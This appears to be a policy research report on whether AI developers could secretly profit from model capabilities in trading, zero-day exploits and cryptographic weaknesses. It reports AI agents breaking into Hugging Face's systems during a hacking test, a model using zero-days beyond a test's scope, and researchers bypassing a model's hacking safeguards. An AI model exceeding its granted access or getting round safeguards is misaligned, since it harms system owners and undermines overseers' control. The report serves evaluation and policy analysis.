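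The models often traded far too much. In one technology-share contest, xAI's Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions, according to a Bloomberg story carried by ThinkAdvisor. Grok had the best result of all 32. If each trade used a tenth of the account and cost 0.1% of the amount traded, 158 trades would use up 1.6% of the account and 1,418 trades about 14%. A model that traded as often as Qwen would need very good predictions to break even. The Hong Kong researchers found that frequent traders did not earn more.

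A profit in one of these contests is very weak evidence of skill. If eight models traded at random and each had an even chance of making money, at least one would make money in more than 99% of contests. *Flat Circle*, a blog that tracked 11 public contests, found that at least one model made money in each contest, but the median model did so in only two.

The contests are also too short to identify a good trader. Suppose a model can earn 20% a year on average, and its returns typically vary by 20 percentage points from year to year. Over two weeks, it would gain about 0.8% on average, with a typical variation of 3.9 points, so it would lose money about 42% of the time. It would have to trade for four years before its average gain was twice the typical variation. Losing a third of the money across 32 results suggests bad trading more than bad luck, but the results were not independent because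 all the models traded similar shares over the same short periods.

Better preparation might improve the results considerably. Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, told Bloomberg that language models need a sophisticated set of tools and a data platform "in order to even give them a chance". Jim Moran, who writes *Flat Circle*, expects the same agents would do better inside a good hedge fund, with its private research and faster trading. Because the contests elicit the models' abilities only weakly, an evaluator who relied on them could seriously underestimate what a developer could achieve.

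An evaluator also cannot infer trading skill from a model's general intelligence. The Hong Kong researchers found that the models with the best scores in reasoning or programming were not necessarily the best traders. They rightly warn against reading much into six weeks of results, but the finding gives some reason to measure trading skill directly.

A developer could also use its model to assist human traders, which none of these contests measured. Mannix (2026), in *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants*, reported that advances in mathematics mean models can plausibly help with trading research. Chris Taylor, a partner at a London trading firm, told Hedgeweek that AI tools are most useful for exploring and carrying out experienced researchers' ideas. He thinks the tools are poor at finding ideas because their training data contain few examples of good research and many of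 bad research. Trading firms keep their good research private, but a developer that hired their researchers could train a model on new examples from them.

### Why backtests mislead

Traders normally backtest a strategy, which means testing it on old prices, before risking money on it. A researcher might fit a simple statistical model to prices up to the end of 2019, freeze it, and see how it would have traded in 2020. The test is fair because the model contains no information from 2020.

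A language model trained in 2026 has learned from text about the pandemic, the market crash of March 2020 and which companies recovered. If a researcher shows it prices from February 2020 and asks what to buy, it may recommend a maker of video-conferencing software because its training data covered what happened next. This is called lookahead bias. Telling the model to ignore later events does not remove what it learned, and hiding dates and company names may fail if it recognises the pattern of prices.

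A fair test has to use events that happened after the model's training data end. If the data end in June 2026, a researcher has only about five months of usable history by early December. When a newer model is released, its training data will probably include those five months, so the researcher has to start again.

Another problem, besides lookahead bias, is that an AI system can quickly propose thousands of strategies, and some will look good by chance. If a researcher tests 1,000 worthless strategies and each has a one-in-twenty chance of passing, about 50 will pass. Taylor said that AI-generated ideas often improve historical results far more than live results, even when researchers correct for the number of ideas tried and take care to avoid lookahead.

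AI developers have an advantage here because they control the training data. Corvane could train a version of its model only on text written before 2020, test it on later years, and use the results to decide whether to trade real money with its method. This would be expensive, and the older version might be less capable. An outside evaluator with two weeks and an ordinary checkpoint cannot run this test, so Corvane's live trading account would be much better evidence than any backtest the evaluator could run.

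### Funds that use AI

Investment funds used AI to predict prices long before modern language models existed. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarises a study by Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu of 7,896 American hedge funds between 2005 and 2024. They classified a fund as AI-driven only if its strategy description mentioned AI techniques for predicting prices and generating trades.

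AI-driven funds beat other hedge funds by about 0.5 percentage points a month before 2017, but since then their advantage has been statistically indistinguishable from zero. Funds that adopted AI early lost their lead too. Over the whole study period, AI funds beat other funds run by the same manager by about 0.35 points a month, which suggests that the higher returns came partly from the AI strategies and not only from good managers.

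Other trading strategies show a similar decline as competitors find them. But the AI funds' returns moved together less than those of other funds in the same category, so they were not all making the same trades. A developer with an unusual method might therefore still profit, although similar language models might produce more similar trades than the varied systems in the study did.

The amounts were small. AI-driven funds held about $12 billion in 2024, so the old advantage of 0.5 percentage points a month would be worth about $720 million a year. The true total may be larger, because many hedge funds choose whether to report to the databases researchers use. A successful fund that is closed to outsiders has little reason to report its returns or describe its methods. The study is good evidence that using AI does not guarantee an advantage, but it offers little evidence about the funds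 that guard their methods most carefully.

The most promising public example is EquiLibre Technologies, a company in Prague that three former Google DeepMind researchers founded in 2022. They had developed an AI that beat professional poker players. EquiLibre uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher reward. In trading, the reward is the money the system makes.

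EquiLibre works with Tower Research Capital, an established trading firm, and has had no losing month in the stock market, according to CFi.CN's *DeepMind扑克AI团队转战量化交易 月月盈利估值5亿* (2026). Its systems trade billions of dollars of American shares a day, and investors valued the company at more than $500 million in mid-2026, according to Tech.eu's *Ex-DeepMind researchers land record Creandum funding to scale AI agents for Nasdaq* (2026). The European venture fund Creandum led the investment, its largest ever. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who advises the company, also invested, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI stock trading startup EquiLibre raises funding at a $500M+ valuation* (2026).

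The amount traded is a poor measure of profit because a fast trader can use the same money many times a day. If EquiLibre traded $2 billion a day and kept 0.01% as profit, it would make $200,000 a day, or about $50 million over 250 trading days. Its unbroken run of profitable months is more informative, but it covers at most a year and a half, and the size of the profits is not public.

EquiLibre's systems specialise in trading, so their success does not show that a general-purpose language model could trade successfully. But EquiLibre is an example of how AI researchers with no background in finance can enter trading by working with an established firm. EquiLibre has a staff of 25, and any large AI developer could assemble a team of that size.

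EquiLibre also had reasons to reveal that its systems make money. It wants to build one of the largest computing centres in central and eastern Europe, and publicity helps it attract investors and researchers. A large developer that already has money and computers would gain much less from the same announcement.

### A trading firm that gave its models away

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by computer, followed the opposite path to Corvane. Liang Wenfeng co-founded it in the mid-2010s, and by 2021 it had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's advanced A100 chips. In 2023 it set up DeepSeek to develop general-purpose AI. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled some of the best American systems. DeepSeek published a paper describing the training and released the model's weights for anyone to download, adapt and use commercially.

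High-Flyer's owners let DeepSeek give its models to all of High-Flyer's competitors, even though High-Flyer had the traders, market data and capital to use a model privately. Many of those competitors would have liked such a tool. Caixin Global (2025) reports that China's computer-driven funds managed about 1.4 trillion yuan by 2025 and that nearly 30% of their strategies used AI. If a strong language model were worth most as a private trading tool, High-Flyer should have been among the first to keep one to itself.

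In a 2024 interview with the Chinese news outlet 36Kr, Liang gave some of his reasons for publishing. He said that keeping technology closed protects a company only temporarily, and that publishing helps to attract talented people. If Liang expected rivals to catch up soon anyway, he had little to lose by publishing, and DeepSeek would become famous.

He may also have thought the models would not trade well. DeepSeek came second in the first Alpha Arena contest, which led to some excitement about its connection with a hedge fund, but DeepSeek V3.2 had the worst result of the ten models in the Hong Kong test. These few weeks of trading are too little evidence to tell whether DeepSeek's models have any special skill in finance.

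High-Flyer did not publish the programs it uses to trade. An evaluator could download DeepSeek's R1 and test it thoroughly but would learn almost nothing about how the hedge fund trades. This secrecy is not sinister, because High-Flyer is known to be a hedge fund and hedge funds are expected to protect their strategies. But a company can be unusually open about one kind of AI while keeping another private, so its openness is not evidence about the AI it hasn't released.

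### Why public failure does not settle the question

Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that no AI trading bot he followed had yet shown a lasting edge. He also predicted that when such strategies start to work, "you will not hear about it for a while", because trading profits are worth more than attention. If he is right, the models in public contests will keep losing money even after someone has built a profitable one.

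The poor results of publicly released models are only weak evidence against a hidden success, but silence is not evidence for one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that some developer has a secret and very profitable trading model. If such a model exists, there may be a 90% chance that the public has heard nothing about it. If none exists, silence is certain. Silence should therefore lower the observer's estimate slightly, from 5% to about 4.5%. The poor results of released models should lower it further, because an unreleased model often resembles the ones a developer has already sold. If the observer thinks such results are half as likely when a secret success exists, the estimate falls to about 2.3%. These numbers are invented, but silence could raise the estimate only if it were more likely when a secret model exists than when none does.

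Rumours that a particular company is trading are weak evidence, because the argument for secret trading is simple and persuasive enough that people could start them without inside knowledge. gentic.news suggests watching for unusual hiring from finance and for hedge funds that invest in AI companies, but these signs are also ambiguous. A developer that sells its models to banks needs people who understand banking, and hedge funds invest in AI companies for the same reasons as other investors. Brokerage statements would be much better evidence because they would show whether a developer was trading and how much it had made.

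## Claude Mythos Preview and the market for software vulnerabilities

A developer whose model hacks well could sell the software flaws it finds, because a market for secret flaws already exists. Someone who discovers a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about, can report it to the maker, which may pay a reward called a bug bounty. They can also sell it to a broker, who resells it to police forces and intelligence agencies. These customers want an exploit, a way to use the flaw that works only until the maker fixes it. Brokers therefore pay sellers to keep the flaw secret, often in instalments that end if a fix appears.

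### What a secret flaw is worth

In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for a set of exploits that could break into an iPhone. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, offered up to $20 million in 2023. Apple's highest bounty was $1 million until late 2025, when the company doubled it and added bonuses that can raise a payment above $5 million. Many open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, offer no bounty.

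Advertised prices are maximums for the hardest targets, and actual payments can be much lower. The FBI paid about $900,000 in 2016 for a tool that opened one iPhone, according to Senator Dianne Feinstein. In 2025 a former executive at the American defence contractor L3Harris pleaded guilty to selling parts of at least eight of the company's exploits to a Russian broker. The executive received about $1.3 million, and prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million.

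Zero-days can stay secret for years. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) found that more than 200 exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years before the flaw became public. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter more than 9.5 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated the same year, from software makers' bug records, that people independently rediscover 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. Both figures may be right, because exploit sellers look for flaws that others are likely to miss.

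These estimates predate AI models that search for flaws. Such models could make the secrets much shorter-lived. Suppose an exploit is worth $1 million a year to its owner, who discounts future income at 10% a year. By the formula used earlier for Corvane's trading secret, the exploit is worth about $4.1 million if it lasts 6.9 years on average. If rivals' models shorten its average life to six months, it is worth about $480,000. A developer that hoarded flaws would have to expect this loss of value, because a rival with a similar model could find the same flaws.

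### What AI agents could take from smart contracts

In December 2025 Anthropic published *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits*, which compares the money AI agents could steal with the cost of running them. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds cryptocurrency and pays it out according to fixed rules. A flaw in a smart contract is unusually easy to price because anyone can see how much money the contract holds. The researchers ran every attack on a simulated copy of the blockchain, so nobody lost any money.

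They first tested ten models on 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Together, the models succeeded on 207 and took $550 million in simulated funds. But some models' training data may have included accounts of the thefts, the same problem that spoils backtests of trading strategies. On contracts robbed after the models' training data ended, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together took up to $4.6 million.

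The researchers then gave Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 the harder task of searching 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in all. Running GPT-5 on every contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which left a potential profit of $218.

The margin could widen quickly. The number of tokens (short pieces of text) that Claude models needed for a successful attack had fallen by about 70% over four generations. If GPT-5's costs fell as much, the same search would cost about $1,040 and make a profit of $2,650. An AI developer would also pay less than a customer, because it would pay only for its own computing. Newer models are also more capable. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm reported that GPT-5.3-Codex completed 72% of the attack tasks in their EVMbench test, compared with 32% for GPT-5.

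Taking the money would still be theft. If the contracts' owners instead paid a tenth of the amount at risk as a bounty, GPT-5's search would have lost about $3,100. Even the $4.6 million is less than OpenAI's current hourly revenue. A criminal with stolen access to a model might find this attractive, but a large developer would be risking prosecution for very little money.

### What Anthropic announced and what it held back

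Anthropic soon had a model that could find flaws worth far more. A draft blog post about it leaked because of human error and a misconfigured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, a few weeks later, on 7 April 2026. By then the company had been warning American officials about it for at least a month, according to Axios reporting cited in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*.

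Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The developers had already fixed both.

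Anthropic did not publish the details of flaws that had not yet been fixed. For many of them, it published a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that is computed from a document but does not reveal its contents. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed since April. This method lets a developer prove later that it knew something without disclosing it at the time, but readers cannot assess the claim until the document is released.

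The company also kept the model off general sale. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use it only for defence. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

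Outsiders could check only part of this. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* calls the published examples "a highlight reel" because Anthropic did not reveal how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. Security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but those cases are a small share of the thousands of reported flaws, and the agreement rate does not measure how often the model's unfiltered output contains false alarms.

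The security company AISLE found that small, freely available models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised, but AISLE had given those models the pieces of code that contained the flaws. Spencer Whitman of the security company Gray Swan told Nolan that finding weak points among millions of lines of code is much of the difficulty. AISLE's result is a good reason to think attackers could do more with existing models than most people assumed, but it does not show that those models could replace Mythos Preview.

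*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites two results from outside Anthropic that also suggest the new model was a real advance. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated network break-in from start to finish. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6.

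### The wider release

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that checking and fixing them had become the bottleneck. Anthropic expected many other AI developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, which passes requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Approved defenders could use Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the restrictions on hacking lifted. Both cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, so the $375 job now cost $150. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, the company had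 considered existing safeguards inadequate.

The release lasted three days. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic shut off both for everyone because it could not check customers' nationality in real time. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that other public models could find the same flaws. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company also promised to expand officials' early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security.

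It is unclear whether Anthropic's publicity contributed to the order. Amazon's researchers might have tested a new Claude model regardless of what Anthropic had said about hacking, but officials had heard for two months that this one was exceptionally dangerous. Another developer could reasonably conclude that announcing a dangerous ability makes a sudden loss of sales more likely.

Anthropic has continued to restrict the strongest version. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams still have to apply for it.

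### Why Anthropic spoke up

Anthropic's stated reason was defence. It argued that such abilities would soon spread to people who would misuse them, and that defenders needed to start fixing software first. Its actions fit this reason well, because every flaw it reported to a software maker became worthless to brokers, and every partner that fixed its software made the model less useful for attacks. The $100 million in credits is weaker evidence of sacrifice, because $100 million is what customers would have paid, and the computing probably cost Anthropic much less.

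Anthropic also gave up less than the prices of zero-days suggest. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, reports that its revenue was running at $30 billion a year, or about $82 million a day. If it had secretly sold 100 flaws for $5 million each, it would have made $500 million, about six days' revenue. It probably couldn't have sold that many at that price, since a buyer that already has one way into a phone will pay less for a second. The sales would also have given buyers ways to attack Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose goodwill is worth more to Anthropic than the flaws. Hiding the flaws to sell them would therefore have been a bad deal for Anthropic even if it had no concern for safety.

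Speaking publicly about Mythos, on the other hand, was good for business. Paulo Shakarian, a professor at Syracuse University, told Nolan that the approach "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". Those officers influence which AI products large companies buy, and Anthropic was reportedly preparing to list its shares. OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic on a podcast of using "fear-based marketing" to promote Mythos (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). Serazio (2026) similarly argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction can advertise the technology's power.

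Altman runs a competitor, and within about a week of the Mythos announcement OpenAI had restricted access to its own hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. The accusation may still be fair, but a warning can be both good marketing and true, and Mozilla's 271 repairs are hard to explain as hype. The marketing motive is reassuring for evaluators, because a developer that gains customers by revealing a dangerous ability has a selfish reason to reveal it.

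A shortage of computing power could explain the restricted release, but not why the announcement discussed hacking. Richard Whaling of the security start-up Charlemagne Labs suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer such a large model to everyone. The June release of Fable 5 gives this some support, because Anthropic planned to remove that model from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it as a standard part of them only when it had enough capacity.

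Limiting access to 50 vetted organisations also makes distillation harder, in which rivals train their own models on a better model's answers. The April announcement did not mention distillation. In June Anthropic said it had found large-scale attempts to copy Claude in this way, and it made Fable 5 pass suspicious requests to the weaker model. Anthropic presented this as a safety measure, on the grounds that a copy might have no safeguards, but it also protects the company's lead. Announcing a capability reduces that protection, as in Ding's model, because rivals learn what is possible.

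The leak makes the decision harder to interpret. Once reporters had the draft, Anthropic could no longer keep the model's existence secret. The draft included a warning about attacks that would outpace defenders, so the company had probably intended to publish such a warning anyway. Its early warnings to officials also suggest that it did not want to hide the ability from the government.

### OpenAI slows Astra

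Four months later OpenAI made a similar disclosure about its own unreleased model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the government that it planned to delay the release.

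OpenAI was already under pressure to tighten its security. Its AI agents, not including Astra, had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that type for longer. It also began monitoring far more of its models' activity, which added about 20% to the computing cost of that activity.

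By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. It had also used two zero-days during a test meant to measure its skill with known flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. The company restarted the large training run on 28 August and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

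A pause in training is better evidence of sincerity than a warning alone, because a developer that pauses loses time against its rivals. It is unclear how much time OpenAI lost. The company had not published a release date, and the model came out less than four weeks after the first announcement. In February, Anthropic had weakened its own commitment to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on.

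OpenAI took precautions because it could not rule the ability out, an approach that leaves a developer with much less to gain from a weak test. But OpenAI ran the tests itself and decided whether the result was worrying enough to act on. A developer that would lose more from a delay could test less thoroughly, and outsiders would not know about the model until its release.

### Who should get the model first

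Software makers usually get about 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer publishes it. Landolt and colleagues argue that this practice works less well when attackers can use AI to find the same flaw. Defenders then need both advance notice of the flaw and a better model than the attackers have. An AI developer can provide that model by giving defenders access to a new one first.

In their theory, a developer chooses how long defenders have the new model before everyone else, and then a defender and an attacker race to patch or exploit each flaw. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. Each step has a fixed chance of success in any week, so a step with a 25% chance takes four weeks on average.

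The researchers estimate that Mythos Preview has a 31% chance per week of finding a flaw, 26% of building an exploit, 31% of writing a patch and 37% of testing it. For the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the figures are 22%, 14%, 24% and 29%. Shipping a tested patch takes one week. Adding up the average times gives the following results for a single flaw.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Average weeks until an exploit is ready | Average weeks until a patch ships |
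|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Everyone | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Defenders only | 11.7 | 10.2 |
| Attackers only | 7.1 | 13.2 |

If everyone has the model, both sides work faster, but the attacker's head start grows from a week and a half to three weeks. Only the third arrangement puts the defender ahead. Attacks still happen because users take time to install patches and attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was. In the full calculation, with two flaws at once, early access for defenders makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than under a public release.

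It is therefore best to give defenders the model first, let them fix what they find, and only then release it to everyone. Landolt and colleagues calculate that Anthropic should have given defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access, or 12 if there were only one flaw to fix. Nine weeks passed between the April announcement and Fable 5, although some partners had started earlier. The theory does not include safeguards, and Fable 5's were meant to keep attackers from using its hacking ability, so Anthropic didn't necessarily end exclusive access too soon.

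The recommendation to let defenders go first is much more reliable than the number of weeks. Another AI model, GPT-5.1, estimated the weekly chances of success from benchmark results, in the role of five kinds of security expert. When the researchers varied these estimates, early access remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of their simulations, depending on the model being released. The number of weeks also depends on what a delay costs the developer. The researchers had no data on this cost, so they chose one from the range in which a temporary delay is the best policy.

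They also leave out competition between developers. If a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards, the defenders' advantage ends early, whatever the first developer does. Even without a rival, a developer bears the cost of waiting while most of the benefit goes to others, so it may wait less time than would be best for society.

The researchers do not consider the case in the last row of the table. In their theory, a developer that withholds a model from everyone doesn't use it either. A developer that kept its model secret and sold exploits to brokers would give attackers the benefit of the new model while defenders still had the old one. By the same estimates, exploits would be ready about six weeks before the patches.

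## The unpublished cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

AI models can also find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. A software maker can patch an ordinary flaw in one program, but a mathematical weakness affects every program that relies on the same method, and replacing the method everywhere can take years. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had found such weaknesses, without saying where. Neither company obviously gained from withholding the details, but investors reacted so strongly to the news that anyone who had known in advance could have made a lot of money.

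### What the companies told and withheld

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but they brought forward their switch to the new standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

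They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Without the dates, outsiders cannot check how prompt the reports were. When Anthropic kept software flaws secret in April, it published hashes that would later prove what it had known, but the December statement contained nothing similar.

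*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the private discussions had begun in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This is consistent with the joint statement, because a weakness can make an attack easier without making it practical.

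The government then asked the companies to pause the research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told Reuters all three had done so. They said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped since November. VandeHei was unsure whether all three had complied. The joint statement did not mention a pause.

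The public first heard about the findings on 2 December, when the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA described a "significant threat" and told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch. Both descriptions can be right, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once an attack becomes practical.

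The next day, British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery about cryptography in current use and also saw no immediate threat, according to a report in The Register that Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Their confirmation makes it less likely that the companies were exaggerating, but outsiders cannot tell from it how serious the weaknesses are.

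*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected several experts' guesses about which methods were affected. Matthew Prince, whose internet company Cloudflare had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two most common older methods, were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", but cryptographers call a method broken if any attack beats its intended level of security, even if the attack is impractical.

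Many people confused these findings with research Anthropic had published on 30 November. That research concerned lattices, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards, and described a theoretical attack that outside cryptographers judged impractical. The joint statement said the two were unrelated. In July, Anthropic had also published attacks on a proposed signature method and a weakened version of a common cipher. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) noted that these attacks did not affect systems in use. Anthropic seems to publish attacks that don't threaten systems in use and withhold the details of those that do, which is a reasonable policy for limiting harm.

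### The fall in Bitcoin

Owners of Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, authorise payments with signatures based on elliptic curves. Anyone who could forge those signatures could spend other people's coins. The joint statement did not say whether the weaknesses affected the mathematics Bitcoin uses.

| Time (US Eastern) | Bitcoin's price |
|---|---|
| 1 December | $61,243, the highest of the week |
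| 3 December, morning | Down 13% at 7:13 a.m.; a low of $50,926 during the day |
| 3 December, around noon | $54,265 |
| 4 December, morning | $50,330 |
| 4 December, about 5:30 p.m. | Fell about 10% in 30 minutes |
| 5 December, early morning | $43,303, or 29% below the 1 December high |

These prices come from Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026), The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026), BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin slides towards US$50,000* (2026) and Berkowitz's *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (2026). After the joint statement, the price rose briefly to nearly $44,700 but lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

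The warnings very probably caused much of the fall. Bitcoin began to fall sharply the day after the NSA's notice, while investors bought assets that might benefit from the same news. BNN Bloomberg reported that by the morning of 4 December, Zcash, a cryptocurrency whose developers were working on post-quantum protection, had risen about 30% in a day. The Standard's *Bitcoin slides after encryption alert, Nvidia dips as CEO grilled* reported that shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks gained 13.5% and 14%. A general retreat from risky investments would not explain these gains.

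It is impossible to say how much of the 29% fall came from the warnings. Many cryptocurrency investors trade with borrowed money and have to sell when prices drop, which pushes prices down further. Berkowitz reported that more than 500,000 traders had faced such forced sales by early Saturday. Investors were also worried about interest rates and other risks that week, and were reacting to rumours as well as official warnings. The size of the fall is therefore a poor guide to how serious the weaknesses were.

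There is no public evidence that anyone who knew about the findings traded on them. Bitcoin rose from about $59,200 on 28 November to its high on 1 December, when people at the companies and in government already knew. Heavy selling by insiders would probably have pushed the price down, although small trades might not have left a visible trace.

### Why advance knowledge can be worth too much

The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained in 1971 how a discovery can be worth more to a trader than to society. Inventors can bet on the price changes their inventions will cause, although economists usually worry that inventors earn too little because others copy their work. Eli Whitney spent years defending his patent on the cotton gin, but he could have bought land suitable for growing cotton before anyone else knew about the machine. His profit would have depended on how much land prices rose, which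 need not match the invention's benefit to society.

Suppose Corvane finds a weakness in the cryptography behind a digital token, and the token's price will fall 10% when Corvane publishes. Corvane can take a short position, a bet that the price will fall. It sells $200 million of futures on the token, using $50 million as a deposit, and buys them back after publication for about $180 million. If its own orders move the price against it by an average of 0.5% on both the sale and the purchase, it loses $1.9 million of its $20 million gain and keeps $18.1 million.

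The traders on the other side lose the same $18.1 million, so society gains nothing from the bet itself. Suppose a university would have published the same weakness a month later, and the extra month of warning saves the token's users $1 million. If the research costs $5 million, Corvane makes a large profit from work that leaves society $4 million worse off. Early warning of a weakness that threatened the whole internet, by contrast, could be worth far more than any trading profit. As Hirshleifer argued, the trader's reward does not depend on the value of the warning.

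A short position gives a developer a more temporary reason for secrecy than a trading edge like Medallion's does. Corvane wants secrecy only while it sells the futures. Afterwards it profits from publicizing the weakness, and perhaps from exaggerating it. An evaluator would therefore probably lose only weeks of warning, whereas a secret trading model might stay hidden for years. But a few weeks could matter a great deal to people who need to replace their cryptography.

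The bet is also risky. If the token rises 25% before Corvane can publish, Corvane loses its whole deposit. Reporting the weakness to the government first makes the timing harder to control, because officials might announce it early or ask for a delay. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would make about as much from this trade as it takes in every three hours, which is hardly worth risking a scandal. But the same trade at a thousandth of the size would pay one employee about $18,000, so staff may be more tempted than their employer.

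### What insider-trading law allows

US law lets people trade on information others lack unless they deceive someone to whom they owe a duty. A company and its staff may not trade its shares while they know something important about it that the company has not disclosed. If Corvane were listed and its discovery were likely to raise its share price, neither the company nor its researchers could buy its shares before the announcement.

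Employees also generally cannot use their employer's secrets to trade other companies' securities. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court accepted that secretly trading on information that belongs to someone else can be fraud, which lawyers call misappropriation. The case concerned a lawyer who traded on the planned takeover of a company that his firm's client wanted to buy.

*SEC v. Panuwat* applied the idea to trading in a company that was not part of the deal. In August 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy his employer. Within minutes he bought options on Incyte, a similar drug company, expecting investors to value it more highly after the deal. Incyte's shares rose about 8% when Pfizer and Medivation announced the deal, and he made about $107,000. A jury found him liable in 2024. Medivation's policy had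 forbidden staff to use its confidential information to trade in other listed companies.

By the same reasoning, a Corvane researcher who learned of a cryptographic weakness could break the law by buying shares in a security company before the announcement. Prosecutors or regulators would still have to show that the secret was important to that company's share price. That would be harder to show for a vague mathematical result than it was in Panuwat's case, where Incyte and Medivation were in the same business.

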